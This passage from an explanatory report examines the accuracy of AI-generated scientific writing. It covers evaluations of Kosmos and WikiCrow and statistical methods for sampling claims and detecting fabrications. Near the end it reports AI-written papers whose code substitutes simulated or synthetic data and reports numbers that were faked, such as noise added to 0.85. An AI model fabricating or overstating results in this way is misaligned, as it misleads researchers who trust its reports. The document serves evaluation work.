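More than half of the statements are data analysis, the most accurate type. If the three types were equally common, the same accuracies would give an overall figure of 75%. If half of the statements were syntheses and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the figure would be 71%. Adding 100 data-analysis statements of the usual accuracy to the actual sample would raise its overall accuracy to 82% without making any type of statement more reliable.

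Syntheses made up 19% of the sample but 8 of the 21 errors. Readers are also most likely to act on these statements, because they explain what the results mean. In one report, Kosmos analysed the brains of mice in a state resembling hibernation. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that researchers had kept warm. Kosmos inferred that the brain was remodelling its membranes to cope with the cold. The grader rejected this because the difference was small and might not be enough to preserve the membranes' function, and because the untreated mice fell in between. Even if the measurements were right, a reader would have been left with an unsupported conclusion.

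Evaluators also told the developers that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues think the low score for syntheses probably reflects a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. That is more a problem of judgement than of fabrication. Kosmos also got some data analyses wrong. For example, it reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the warm mice, but the grader found only a weak, non-significant one and thought Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals.

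The 57.9% figure overstates how often a conclusion is sound, because graders assumed that the summary of the results was correct. If a conclusion depends on one data analysis and one statement from the literature, and errors are independent, the chance that both premises are right and the inference is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. This is a rough illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be fully independent and the 57.9% is very uncertain with only 19 syntheses.

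The launch announcement for Kosmos gave the accuracy of its "conclusions" as 79.4%. This is misleading because the figure covers every type of statement, and the type that best fits the word "conclusions" scored more than 20 percentage points lower.

### An outside test in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses Kosmos had proposed about the effects of radiation. They repeated each analysis and checked whether the genes Kosmos had singled out did better than genes picked at random.

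| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells activate the p53 pathway | 75.6% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong | False |
| Two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how breast cancer cells respond | 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1, but 34.1% matched OGT | Supported for CDO1 |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | It ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores, but its effect size was ordinary | Uncertain |

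Nusrat and Nusrat summarise this as one supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one. The tally depends on what counts as one claim, as it does for written statements. If OGT and CDO1 count as separate claims, one of four is supported. Under the rule that WikiCrow's graders used, the whole second hypothesis would fail because of OGT, and none of the three hypotheses would pass.

"False" is too strong a word for the p53 result, because the test used only four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12, which is too often to count as significant. Since the data could not have confirmed the hypothesis, they could hardly refute it. The result still counts against Kosmos, which had presented the link as a discovery.

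The evidence for this success is also weaker than it looks. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same dataset as Kosmos, and 39 of their 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching many genes for strong correlations, some gene was bound to stand out. A test on new data would be more convincing.

The prostate cancer score shows a limit of Edison's grading. Higher scores had a statistically significant association with earlier recurrence in the 248 patients (p = 0.007), so a grader told to reproduce that result would probably have marked it as supported. Only the comparison with random scores showed that many arbitrary sets of 12 genes have an effect just as large. The 85.5% accuracy for data analysis means that the calculations could usually be reproduced, but a reproducible result may still be unimportant.

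Three hypotheses from one field are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the pattern in Edison's own results, where Kosmos was much better at calculating than at interpreting.

### The comparison with human writers

WikiCrow's developers respond to its error rate by arguing that people do worse. Rodriques argued that once the articles had become more accurate on average than Wikipedia's, one could imagine producing such summaries on demand, or even rewriting Wikipedia from scratch.

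This argument has considerable merit. Researchers already look up genes on Wikipedia, and replacing an article with a more accurate one would help them even if the new article still had errors. Most human genes had no full article to replace. Rodriques estimated that experts would need about 60,000 hours to write the missing ones, whereas WikiCrow drafted them in a few days.

But Wikipedia's gene articles are not a demanding standard, because a quarter of the sampled statements had citations that didn't support them. Skarlinski and colleagues also tested PaperQA2, the search system behind WikiCrow, against nine paid experts who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. The test used 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. Of the questions they answered, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the experts 73.8%. However, PaperQA2 left about a fifth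 of the questions unanswered for lack of information. Over all questions, it scored 66.0% and the experts 67.7%, which is no real difference.

WikiCrow's advantage over Wikipedia is also smaller when errors are counted per article, because its articles were longer, averaging 1,219 words to Wikipedia's 890. Its rate of cited but unsupported statements was 46% lower, but a typical WikiCrow article would contain only 26% fewer of them, assuming statements were equally long in both sources.

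The comparison also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across articles. The 171 graded statements came from a pool of 240 articles, fewer than one per article. WikiCrow could have been more accurate than Wikipedia on average while producing a few articles that were less accurate than any on Wikipedia, and this sample would be unlikely to reveal them.

As Bayer points out, Skarlinski and colleagues limit their claim to systems that search the literature as WikiCrow does, rather than extending it to AI writing in general. They expected a model such as GPT-4 to invent a lot if it wrote the articles on its own.

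Kosmos can't be defended by comparison with human scientists, because Mitchener and colleagues published no human score next to the 79.4%. Scientists also publish analyses that others can't reproduce and conclusions that go too far, so a comparison might have made Kosmos look better. The developers instead argue that Kosmos is valuable because it searches widely enough to find true and interesting results, and they don't expect it to be right every time. This is reasonable as long as somebody checks the findings before using them. But Mitchener and colleagues also acknowledge that picking out the valuable discoveries takes a lot of expert time, and that no automated method can do it reliably.

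### Evaluations from 2026

Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier version "Legacy Kosmos". The new version writes its own code for each task and talks to the user while it works. The paper gives no figure for the accuracy of the new version's statements, so the 79.4% applies to Legacy Kosmos.

Much of the newer testing measures how well AI systems perform set tasks. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* include BixBench3, which covers large computational biology problems and had results for 20 models by October 2026. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) covers more than 2,400 research problems. These benchmarks are better than a sample of statements for testing whether a system can do a particular job, but they don't measure what share of the sentences in a finished report is true. SciConBench is closer to the WikiCrow evaluation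 because it grades individual claims. However, its results can't be compared with WikiCrow's 83.0% because its main score combines accuracy with coverage.

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, tested whole conclusions in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built an AI scientist called Albert that experiments in five simulated worlds. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those of real science, so a model can't just remember the answers. Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5 and two when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds with either model.

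Rowstron and Chadha wrote the rules, so they know exactly which conclusions are true. Nobody grading WikiCrow or Kosmos could know this. But their scoring is lenient. Each model gets three attempts at a world and only the best one counts, so a model that finds every rule in half of its attempts has a seven in eight chance of full marks. False rules don't lower the score, so a model that finds three rules and invents two more scores the same as one that finds three and invents none. Rowstron and Chadha point out this weakness and would like future versions to penalise false rules.

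## What a sample of claims can and cannot show

Graders checked fewer than 200 statements each from WikiCrow and Kosmos, a small part of what the two systems had written. A well-chosen sample of that size can give a fair estimate of average accuracy. It is much less useful for finding rare fabrications, and it can't show whether a particular unchecked claim is true.

### Random selection and the margin of error

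In simple random sampling, every claim in a collection has the same chance of being selected, and the evaluator uses the sample's accuracy to estimate the accuracy of the whole collection. Some samples give estimates that are too high and others too low, but the method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over all possible samples equals the true accuracy.

A sample of claims is a sound basis for estimating overall accuracy only if the claims are chosen at random. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American public companies, requires every item to have an opportunity to be selected. Mitchener and colleagues instead picked three "representative" Kosmos reports, and no formula can measure how much that choice affected the result. Under the same standard, auditors can't look for missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. A sample of an article's claims likewise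 can't reveal what the article leaves out.

If graders check *n* claims and find that a share *a* is correct, the most common 95% confidence interval is

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of samples. The margin of error is the number after the ±. When accuracy is around 90%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 140 claims, and a margin of one point requires about 3,460. Halving the margin requires four times as many claims.

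This formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%, as *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) shows. The paper studies knowledge graphs, which are databases of short facts such as a person's date of birth. Auditing one is much like evaluating generated text, because both involve many small claims that are expensive to check. If an auditor checks 30 facts and all are correct, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as though the sample had proved the whole database free of errors. If 53 of 55 facts are correct, the interval runs from 91.6% to 101.2%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

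Marchesin and Silvello simulated 1,000 audits of a database that was 99% accurate, and the Wald interval contained the true accuracy in only 20% of them. For a database that was 91% accurate, the figure rose to only 82%.

They recommend the Wilson interval instead. The Wald formula calculates the sampling error from the observed accuracy, so a perfect sample appears to have no error. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy *μ* that would make the observed result unsurprising:

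|*a* − *μ*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n*)

Solving this for *μ*, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If all 30 facts in a sample are correct, the Wilson interval for accuracy is 89% to 100%. Kosmos's 57.9% for syntheses appears to come from 11 out of 19, which gives an interval of about 36% to 77%. That sample is therefore compatible with most of Kosmos's syntheses being unsound or with three quarters of them being reasonable.

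In the simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy more than 95% of the time for both databases. Annotation costs rose by about 23% for the more accurate database and 9% for the other.

Confidence intervals are also easy to misread. The 95% is how often the method produces an interval containing the true accuracy over many samples, not the probability that one particular interval contains it. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, therefore prefer Bayesian credible intervals, which do give that probability. To use them, the auditor must specify how likely each possible accuracy seemed before the check. If all accuracies seemed equally likely, 11 correct out of 19 again gives about 36% to 77%, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

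### Claims from the same article

The formulas above treat checked claims as independent, but claims from the same article often aren't, because they may depend on the same misread source or faulty analysis. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how strongly errors cluster within articles. It is 0 if two claims from the same article are no more alike in accuracy than two claims from different articles, and 1 if the claims in each article are either all right or all wrong.

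In cluster sampling, evaluators draw articles first and then claims within them. If they check *m* claims per article, the variance of the estimate differs from that of a simple random sample of the same size by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of checked claims divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent claims would be equally informative. If the 102 Kosmos statements included 34 from each of the three reports and *ρ* was 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 33 × 0.05 = 2.65, and the 102 statements would be about as informative as 38 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the overall accuracy of 79.4% would then widen from 71–86% to 64–89%.

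The 0.05 is an assumption, but a moderate one. Evaluators who have the results for each article can estimate the design effect by scoring every claim as 1 or 0 and calculating

design effect ≈ *m* × (variance of article scores / variance of single claims)

If the *m* claims in each article were independent, the variance of article scores would be 1/*m* of the variance for single claims, and the design effect would be 1. If the three reports had 34 statements each, of which 31, 27 and 23 were correct, the total would be 81 of 102, the same as the count inferred for Kosmos. The design effect would then be about 2.85, and *ρ*, the correlation between statements in the same report, would be about 0.056.

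However, three reports are too few to estimate *ρ* reliably. Marchesin and Silvello describe a further correction for stratified designs with few clusters. Here it would cut the effective sample size from 38 claims to about eight and widen the interval to roughly 45–95%. The interval would be this wide despite the 102 claims sampled because three reports are little evidence about a system that can write thousands.

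The design effect differs greatly between the two hypothetical sets of 100 articles described earlier, although both are 98% accurate. In the concentrated set, two articles are entirely invented and *ρ* is 1. Checking one claim in an article is as informative as checking all 50, so the design effect is 50. In the scattered set, every article has exactly one false claim, so checking every claim in a single article gives the correct average. There *ρ* is slightly negative and the design effect is zero.

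Evaluators who ignore clustering can easily publish an interval that is too narrow. Marchesin and Silvello warn of "a false sense of precision". When they left out the correction for clustering on a database whose errors were clustered, their intervals missed the true accuracy far more often.

### Many articles or a few

An evaluator who can afford 300 checks has to decide how to spread them. With a *ρ* of 0.05 and an accuracy of about 90%, the choice has the following effect:

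| Articles | Claims checked per article | Effective sample size | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 5 | 250 | 3.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 207 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 30 | 122 | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 8.3 points |

Checking more claims from the same few articles soon adds little information. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of articles divided by *ρ*, so when *ρ* is 0.05, three articles provide no more information than 60 independent claims, however long the articles are.

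Sampling one claim from each of 300 articles gives the most precise average, but graders would have to familiarise themselves with all 300. It also can't show whether errors cluster within articles, because that requires at least two claims from the same article.

If a grader needs time *c*₁ to get to know an article and time *c*₂ to check each claim, the cheapest number of claims per article for a given precision is

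*m* = √((*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

Suppose *ρ* is 0.05 and a grader needs half an hour for each article, plus time to check each claim. The best number of claims per article is seven or eight if each takes ten minutes to check, and about two if each takes two hours. Huang and colleagues found that difficult scientific claims can take hours to settle, so evaluators of scientific reports should usually prefer many articles with a few claims from each. Checking more claims in fewer articles makes sense for someone who wants to know about those particular articles rather than the system that wrote them.

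### Two-stage sampling in database audits

Auditors of knowledge graphs have turned this reasoning into a standard procedure. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) grouped facts by the person or thing they describe, so that an annotator who has worked out which Michael Jordan a fact refers to can quickly check other facts about him. In their tests, identifying the subject took about 45 seconds, and checking each fact took about 25.

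Their method, two-stage weighted cluster sampling, translates directly to articles and claims:

1. Draw an article at random, with a probability proportional to its number of claims.
2. Check up to *m* randomly chosen claims in it and calculate the share that is correct.
3. Repeat with further articles, and average the shares.
4. Stop when the margin of error is small enough, for example five percentage points.

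Long articles have a higher chance of selection, but each selected article counts equally in the average. These two features together make the estimate unbiased for the accuracy of all claims pooled together. If article *i* has *n*ᵢ claims, of which *c*ᵢ are correct, and the collection has *M* claims in total, the expected result of one draw is

Σ (*n*ᵢ/*M*) × (*c*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) = Σ *c*ᵢ/*M*

which is the pooled accuracy. If every article had the same chance of selection, the same calculation would give the average of article scores.

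Gao and colleagues tested two-stage sampling on a database of more than two million facts about films. Annotators took 3.53 hours to check 174 facts drawn by simple random sampling, because each fact concerned a different subject. With two-stage sampling, they checked 178 facts about only 24 subjects in 1.4 hours, which is 60% less time. Both samples had a margin of error of just under five percentage points. On a sports database with 91% accuracy, two-stage sampling saved only about 20%.

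The best *m* in the experiments was between three and five facts per subject. On some data, checking ten or more facts per subject took longer than simple random sampling. Evaluating a database of 130 million facts took about as long as evaluating one of 26 million. Evaluators of AI-written encyclopedias therefore don't need larger samples just because the encyclopedias are growing.

The two methods performed about equally on a database with 99% accuracy, where 20 to 30 facts seemed to be enough. But Gao and colleagues used the Wald interval, and an auditor who stops as soon as the Wald margin is small will stop after a run of correct facts. Marchesin and Silvello found the Wald interval least reliable on this database. They recommend keeping the two-stage method but using the Wilson interval, adjusted for the design effect.

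Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, applied a version of the method to biomedical text. Software had linked terms in research abstracts about the gut and the brain to entries in medical vocabularies, producing 11,184 links. Experts checked 2,749 of them, which gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. They took about 13 seconds to check another link for the same term and 25 seconds when they switched to a new term. Martinelli and colleagues calculate that grouping the links by term took 29% less time than checking the same number in random order.

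That comparison holds the number of checks constant but lets the precision vary. At 91.5% accuracy, a simple random sample of about 120 links gives a margin of five points, and checking them would have taken less than an hour, compared with the 13 hours the experts spent. The published margin also appears too wide. The paper's formula gives at most about two points for the number of links the experts checked, so they could probably have stopped much earlier. Grouping claims saves time on each one, but it shortens an evaluation only if that saving outweighs the time spent checking the extra claims that grouping requires.

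### Sorting claims into strata

In stratified sampling, evaluators sort the claims into groups, or strata, and draw a separate sample from each. They then weight the results by each group's share of the collection:

estimated accuracy = *W*₁*a*₁ + *W*₂*a*₂ + … + *W*_H*a*_H

Here *W* is a group's share of all claims and *a* is its accuracy in the sample. This removes the risk of drawing too many easy claims by chance. It increases precision most when accuracy differs a lot between groups but little within them.

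Stratifying a sample often increases precision only slightly. Sorting the Kosmos statements into data analysis, literature and synthesis would have reduced the variance of the overall estimate by only about 7%, because each type contained both correct and incorrect statements. Gao and colleagues stratified subjects by their number of facts. This cut annotation time by about a quarter on artificial data they had designed so that accuracy varied with the number of facts, but it did not help on the sports database.

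A better reason to stratify is to measure accuracy in a small but important group. Measuring the accuracy of Kosmos's syntheses to within ten percentage points would take about 94 of them. Syntheses made up 19% of the statements, so a simple random sample would need about 500 statements to include that many. With stratified sampling, an evaluator can draw the 94 syntheses directly.

In *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use language models to predict which facts are correct. They use the predictions only to sort the facts into groups, and people check a sample from every group. This seems safer than accepting the predictions as correct, because a wrong prediction only puts a fact in an unsuitable group, which makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The method reduced annotation costs by 11% to 54%.

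### The chance of finding no fabrications

Estimating an average is the easier task. Suppose that a share *p* of the claims in a large collection is fabricated. A randomly chosen claim is free of fabrication with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independently chosen claims are all free of it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of claims are fabricated, 171 checks, the number of WikiCrow statements that graders appear to have scored, will turn up none 18% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an evaluator needs *n* to be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*):

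| Share of claims that are fabricated | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Checking 2,995 statements would cost about $30,000 at the $10 per statement that WikiCrow's graders earned. It would take more than 1,900 hours at the pace of the doctoral students who graded research reports for Huang and colleagues.

Even then, the evaluator would know little about how common fabrication is. If they found three fabricated claims in the 2,995 checks, the Wilson interval for the rate would run from 0.03% to 0.29%, a nearly ninefold range.

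A sample with no fabrications does set an upper limit on the rate. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of 171 claims contains no fabrications, the evaluator can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the fabrication rate is below about 1.8%. A collection of 5,000 claims could still contain almost 90 fabrications.

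Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for side effects, since zero observed cases don't prove that a drug is harmless. The second question also applies to generated text, because a grader who never opens the cited papers will find no invented references, however many claims the sample contains.

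The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. Drug companies use 3/*n* to assign frequencies to side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make those effects look more common than they are. Likewise, finding no fabrications in a sample of 100 claims doesn't show that 3% of claims are fabricated, only that the sample was too small to rule out that rate.

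### Samples from a single article

An article with 50 claims is so small that every check noticeably changes what remains. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, set out the mathematics for election audits, where officials recount some precincts to find out whether anyone has tampered with the results. If *B* of an article's *N* claims are false, the chance that *n* checks miss all of them is

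(*N* − *B*)/*N* × (*N* − *B* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *B* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

If one of 50 claims is false and ten are checked, the chance of missing it is 49/50 × 48/49 × … × 40/41. This simplifies to 40/50, the four-in-five chance mentioned earlier. If three claims are false, the chance of catching at least one rises from 20% to 50%.

If only one of the 50 claims is false, the reader must check 48 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes more sense to check them all. Rivest notes that an auditor who wants to know whether any fraud occurred must, in the worst case, test every item.

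Samples become more efficient as the number of bad items rises. Rivest gives a simple approximation for the number of checks needed for 95% confidence:

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − *e*^(−3/*B*))

If ten of 400 precincts are corrupted, this gives 104, and the exact answer is 103. The plain rule of three gives 120 because it ignores that auditors don't recount the same precinct twice.

### Finding fabrications that cluster

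The best way to look for false claims also depends on how they are spread. In the scattered and concentrated sets, an evaluator with 50 checks has the following chances of finding at least one false claim:

| Use of the 50 checks | Scattered set | Concentrated set |
|---|---|---|
| One claim from each of 50 articles | 64% | 75% |
| All 50 claims in one article | 100% | 2% |

Spreading the checks across articles is the better choice for an evaluator who doesn't know the pattern, because it works reasonably well for both sets. Reading one whole article works perfectly for the scattered set but is nearly useless for the concentrated one.

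In İlter's survey papers, all 13 fabricated references were in four of the 50 papers. Someone who checked every reference in ten randomly chosen papers would read about 1,800 of the 9,012 references and have a 40% chance of finding no fabrications. If they instead drew 1,800 references at random from all 50 papers, that chance would fall to about 5%.

The rule of three has the same weakness. It assumes that checks are independent, so a clean sample from a few articles rules out much less than the formula suggests. If graders check 300 claims in three articles and find nothing wrong, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% on the fabrication rate. But if fabrications tend to fill whole articles, the graders have in effect checked only three items, and a system that fabricates one article in five would pass this test about half the time (0.8³).

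### Discovery sampling

According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, financial auditors use discovery sampling to find out whether a population contains at least one instance of something rare, such as a fraudulent transaction. The auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest unacceptable error rate, then uses these and the population size to calculate the sample size. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes that the true error rate is below the unacceptable rate.

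An example in the PCAOB's standard sets the tolerable rate of departures from a company's procedures at 5%. If an auditor checks 60 items and finds no departures, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. This agrees with the rule of three, as 3/60 is 5%. If the auditor finds two or more departures, the risk may be too high.

An evaluator could test an AI system in the same way. If fabrication in 1% of claims is unacceptable, the evaluator draws 299 claims, ideally from 299 articles, and fails the system at the first fabricated one. When a system fabricates often, this test takes fewer checks than a precise estimate because the evaluator can stop early. At a fabrication rate of 5%, the evaluator finds the first fabricated claim after an average of 20 checks.

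However, a pass is easy to overinterpret. A system with a rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. A failure doesn't prove that the rate exceeds 1% either, since the 0.1% system fails about one time in four. The test can fail a system that rarely fabricates claims and pass one that does so more often, so a single result is a poor basis for ranking two systems.

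Under the auditing standard, the kind of error also matters, not just the number. Discovering fraud ordinarily calls for considering the implications more broadly than discovering a mistake does. The same approach is sensible for generated text. A misread number can be an isolated slip, but an invented experiment raises doubts about every result the article attributes to it, so the evaluator should check the rest of the article before returning to the random sample.

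Under the standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as a single transaction large enough to distort the accounts, and sample only from the rest. For a scientific article, this would mean checking all the central findings and a random selection of background claims.

### Aiming at risky claims

Evaluators can find more fabrications with the same number of checks if they focus on suspicious claims, such as precise numbers without a visible source and references that don't appear in any database. But a sample that favours such claims will make a system look worse than it is, unless the evaluator corrects for how the claims were chosen.

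The correction is to give every claim *i* a known probability of selection, *π*ᵢ, and then to count each checked claim 1/*π*ᵢ times:

estimated fabrication rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *x*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

The sum runs over the checked claims, and *x*ᵢ is 1 for a fabricated claim and 0 for any other. A fabricated claim enters the sample with probability *π*ᵢ and then contributes 1/*π*ᵢ, so its expected contribution is 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as every claim has a chance of being selected.

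For example, suppose that a collection has 5,000 claims, of which 50 are fabricated. A screening program marks 500 claims as risky, and these include 45 of the fabricated ones. The evaluator can afford 300 checks:

| | Simple random sample | Targeted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Risky claims checked | about 30 | 200 of 500 |
| Other claims checked | about 270 | 100 of 4,500 |
| Fabricated claims found, on average | 3 | 18 |
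| Fabrication rate without weights, on average | 1% | 6% |
| Fabrication rate with weights, on average | 1% | 1% |
| Standard error of the weighted rate | 0.56 points | 0.34 points |

In the targeted sample, each risky claim has a weight of 2.5 and every other claim has a weight of 45. The targeted sample contains six times as many fabrications and also gives a more precise estimate of the overall fabrication rate.

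Its weak point is the large group of supposedly safe claims. About nine times out of ten, the 100 checks there will find no fabricated claims. Even then, by the rule of three, up to 3% of the group, or 135 claims, could be fabricated, far more than the 45 fabricated claims in the risky group. When the checks do find one, it represents 45 claims and raises the estimated rate by 0.9 points. If the screening program misses a whole type of fabrication, the estimate remains unbiased but may vary widely from one sample to the next.

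An evaluator can calculate the weights only if the selection probabilities were recorded. Huang and colleagues chose statements for their benchmark by importance and risk, which is a good way to collect difficult cases for testing a checker. But they didn't draw the statements with known probabilities, so the share of false statements in the benchmark can't be converted into an accuracy for the full reports.

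### Claims outside the sample

Suppose graders check 500 random claims from a collection of 5,000, find that 98% are correct, and fix the ten false ones. If the full collection was also 98% accurate, 90 false claims remain among the 4,500 that nobody checked, so those claims are still 98% accurate. The sample lets the graders estimate the collection's accuracy, but they can vouch individually only for the 500 claims they checked.

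Election auditors can leave some precincts unchecked because a small amount of tampering wouldn't change the winner. In Rivest's example, a candidate wins by one percentage point in a county with 400 precincts. If nobody would dare alter more than 20% of the votes in a precinct, a cheat would need to corrupt at least ten precincts to reverse the result. Recounting 103 precincts is enough because the audit only has to be likely to find a corrupted precinct when there are at least ten.

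Some scientific work can similarly tolerate a few errors. If an AI system extracts 400 data values from papers and the conclusion would hold even if any nine were wrong, checking 103 random values can provide good evidence for the conclusion, though not for each value. A reader who relies on one specific finding needs that finding to be correct.

Correct claims in the sample can make the rest of the same article more or less trustworthy, depending on the pattern of errors. In the concentrated set, if one claim in an article is correct, so are the other 49. In the scattered set, each article has one false claim, so finding ten correct claims raises the chance that any given one of the remaining 40 is false from 2% to 2.5%. A reader who knows only the average accuracy therefore can't tell whether a successful spot check is reassuring.

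## From the share of false claims to the share of affected articles

The chance that an article contains any false claim depends on the average error rate, its length and how strongly false claims cluster.

### Independent claims

Suppose that each claim is false with probability *p*, whatever the other claims in the article are like. As with a random sample, all *n* claims in an article are then correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the article has at least one false claim is

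1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is the share of fabricated claims, the same formula gives the share of articles with a fabricated claim.

| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims per article | 50 claims | 100 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |
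| 10% | 65% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At 98% accuracy, nearly two thirds of 50-claim articles contain a false claim. When *n* × *p* is far below 1, the share of affected articles is close to *n* × *p*, so doubling article length almost doubles the share.

A publisher can also start from *q*, the share of affected articles it is willing to accept, and work out the error rate it needs:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*)

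To keep false claims out of 95% of its 50-claim articles, it needs an error rate of about 0.1%, or an accuracy of 99.9%.

If articles differ in length, the correct method is to apply the formula to each one and average the results. Using the average length instead overestimates the share of affected articles. A long article is already almost certain to contain an error, so its extra claims add little to its risk, but they still raise the average length.

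### Clustered claims

If claims aren't independent, the average only sets limits on the share of affected articles. When every article has *n* claims, the share is lowest, at *p*, if every claim in the affected articles is false. It is highest if the false claims are spread as evenly as possible across articles, at *n* × *p* or 100%, whichever is lower. For 50 claims per article and an error rate of 2%, the limits are 2% and 100%. The concentrated and scattered sets described earlier lie at these limits, and independent claims would give 64%.

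The beta-binomial model covers the range between independence and full concentration. It gives each article its own error rate and treats the claims within an article as independent at that rate. The article rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. These determine the average error rate and the intracluster correlation:

*p* = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

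*ρ* = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1)

When *α* + *β* is large, all articles have an error rate close to *p*. When it is small, most articles are either almost entirely correct or almost entirely false. The chance that all *n* claims in an article are correct is

*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *n* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *n* − 1)

The first factor equals 1 − *p*. Each later factor is slightly higher, because every correct claim is evidence that the article has a low error rate. Under independence, all the factors would be 1 − *p*, so clustering raises the chance that an article is free of errors. For 50 claims and an error rate of 2%, the model gives:

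| Intracluster correlation *ρ* | Articles with a false claim | False claims in an affected article, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11.6 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 |

In every row, the product of the two results is *n* × *p*, or one false claim per article. Clustering doesn't change that average, so if fewer articles are affected, each affected article must contain more false claims on average.

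### How FabScore checks a paper

Testing these models requires data on every claim in many articles. In *FABSCORE* (2026), Chen and colleagues collected such data for the reported results of 144 AI-written papers whose code was available. They used a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs. It works in four stages:

1. The agent lists every number in the results tables, every numerical result in the text of the results section and every figure. Each one is a claim. It ignores settings, such as the number of training rounds, and results that repeat a table entry.
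2. It compares the claims with the code, data files and logs, and settles those it can without running anything.
3. It runs the relevant code for the remaining claims.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved results or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
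| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The procedure matches, but the reported numbers don't match its output | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The files contain nothing relevant, or too little to decide | 28.8% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims. If a claim fits more than one kind, the agent records only the one that comes first in an experiment (data, then procedure, then results). The 3.0% for result fabrication therefore undercounts misreported numbers.

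Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort the fabricated claims by cause. In 44.6% of experiment fabrications, simulated or fixed values replaced part of the experiment. One paper defined its success rate as the share of trials that reached a goal and reported 85.5%, but its evaluation script produced the figure by adding random noise to 0.85. Another 24.0% of experiment fabrications came from wrong formulas, and 18.8% from code whose steps differed from those in the paper. In 64.6% of data fabrications, synthetic data replaced the real data the paper described. Among result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted logs or other saved files, so a careful reader could have found them in those files without running any code.

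### Rates by source

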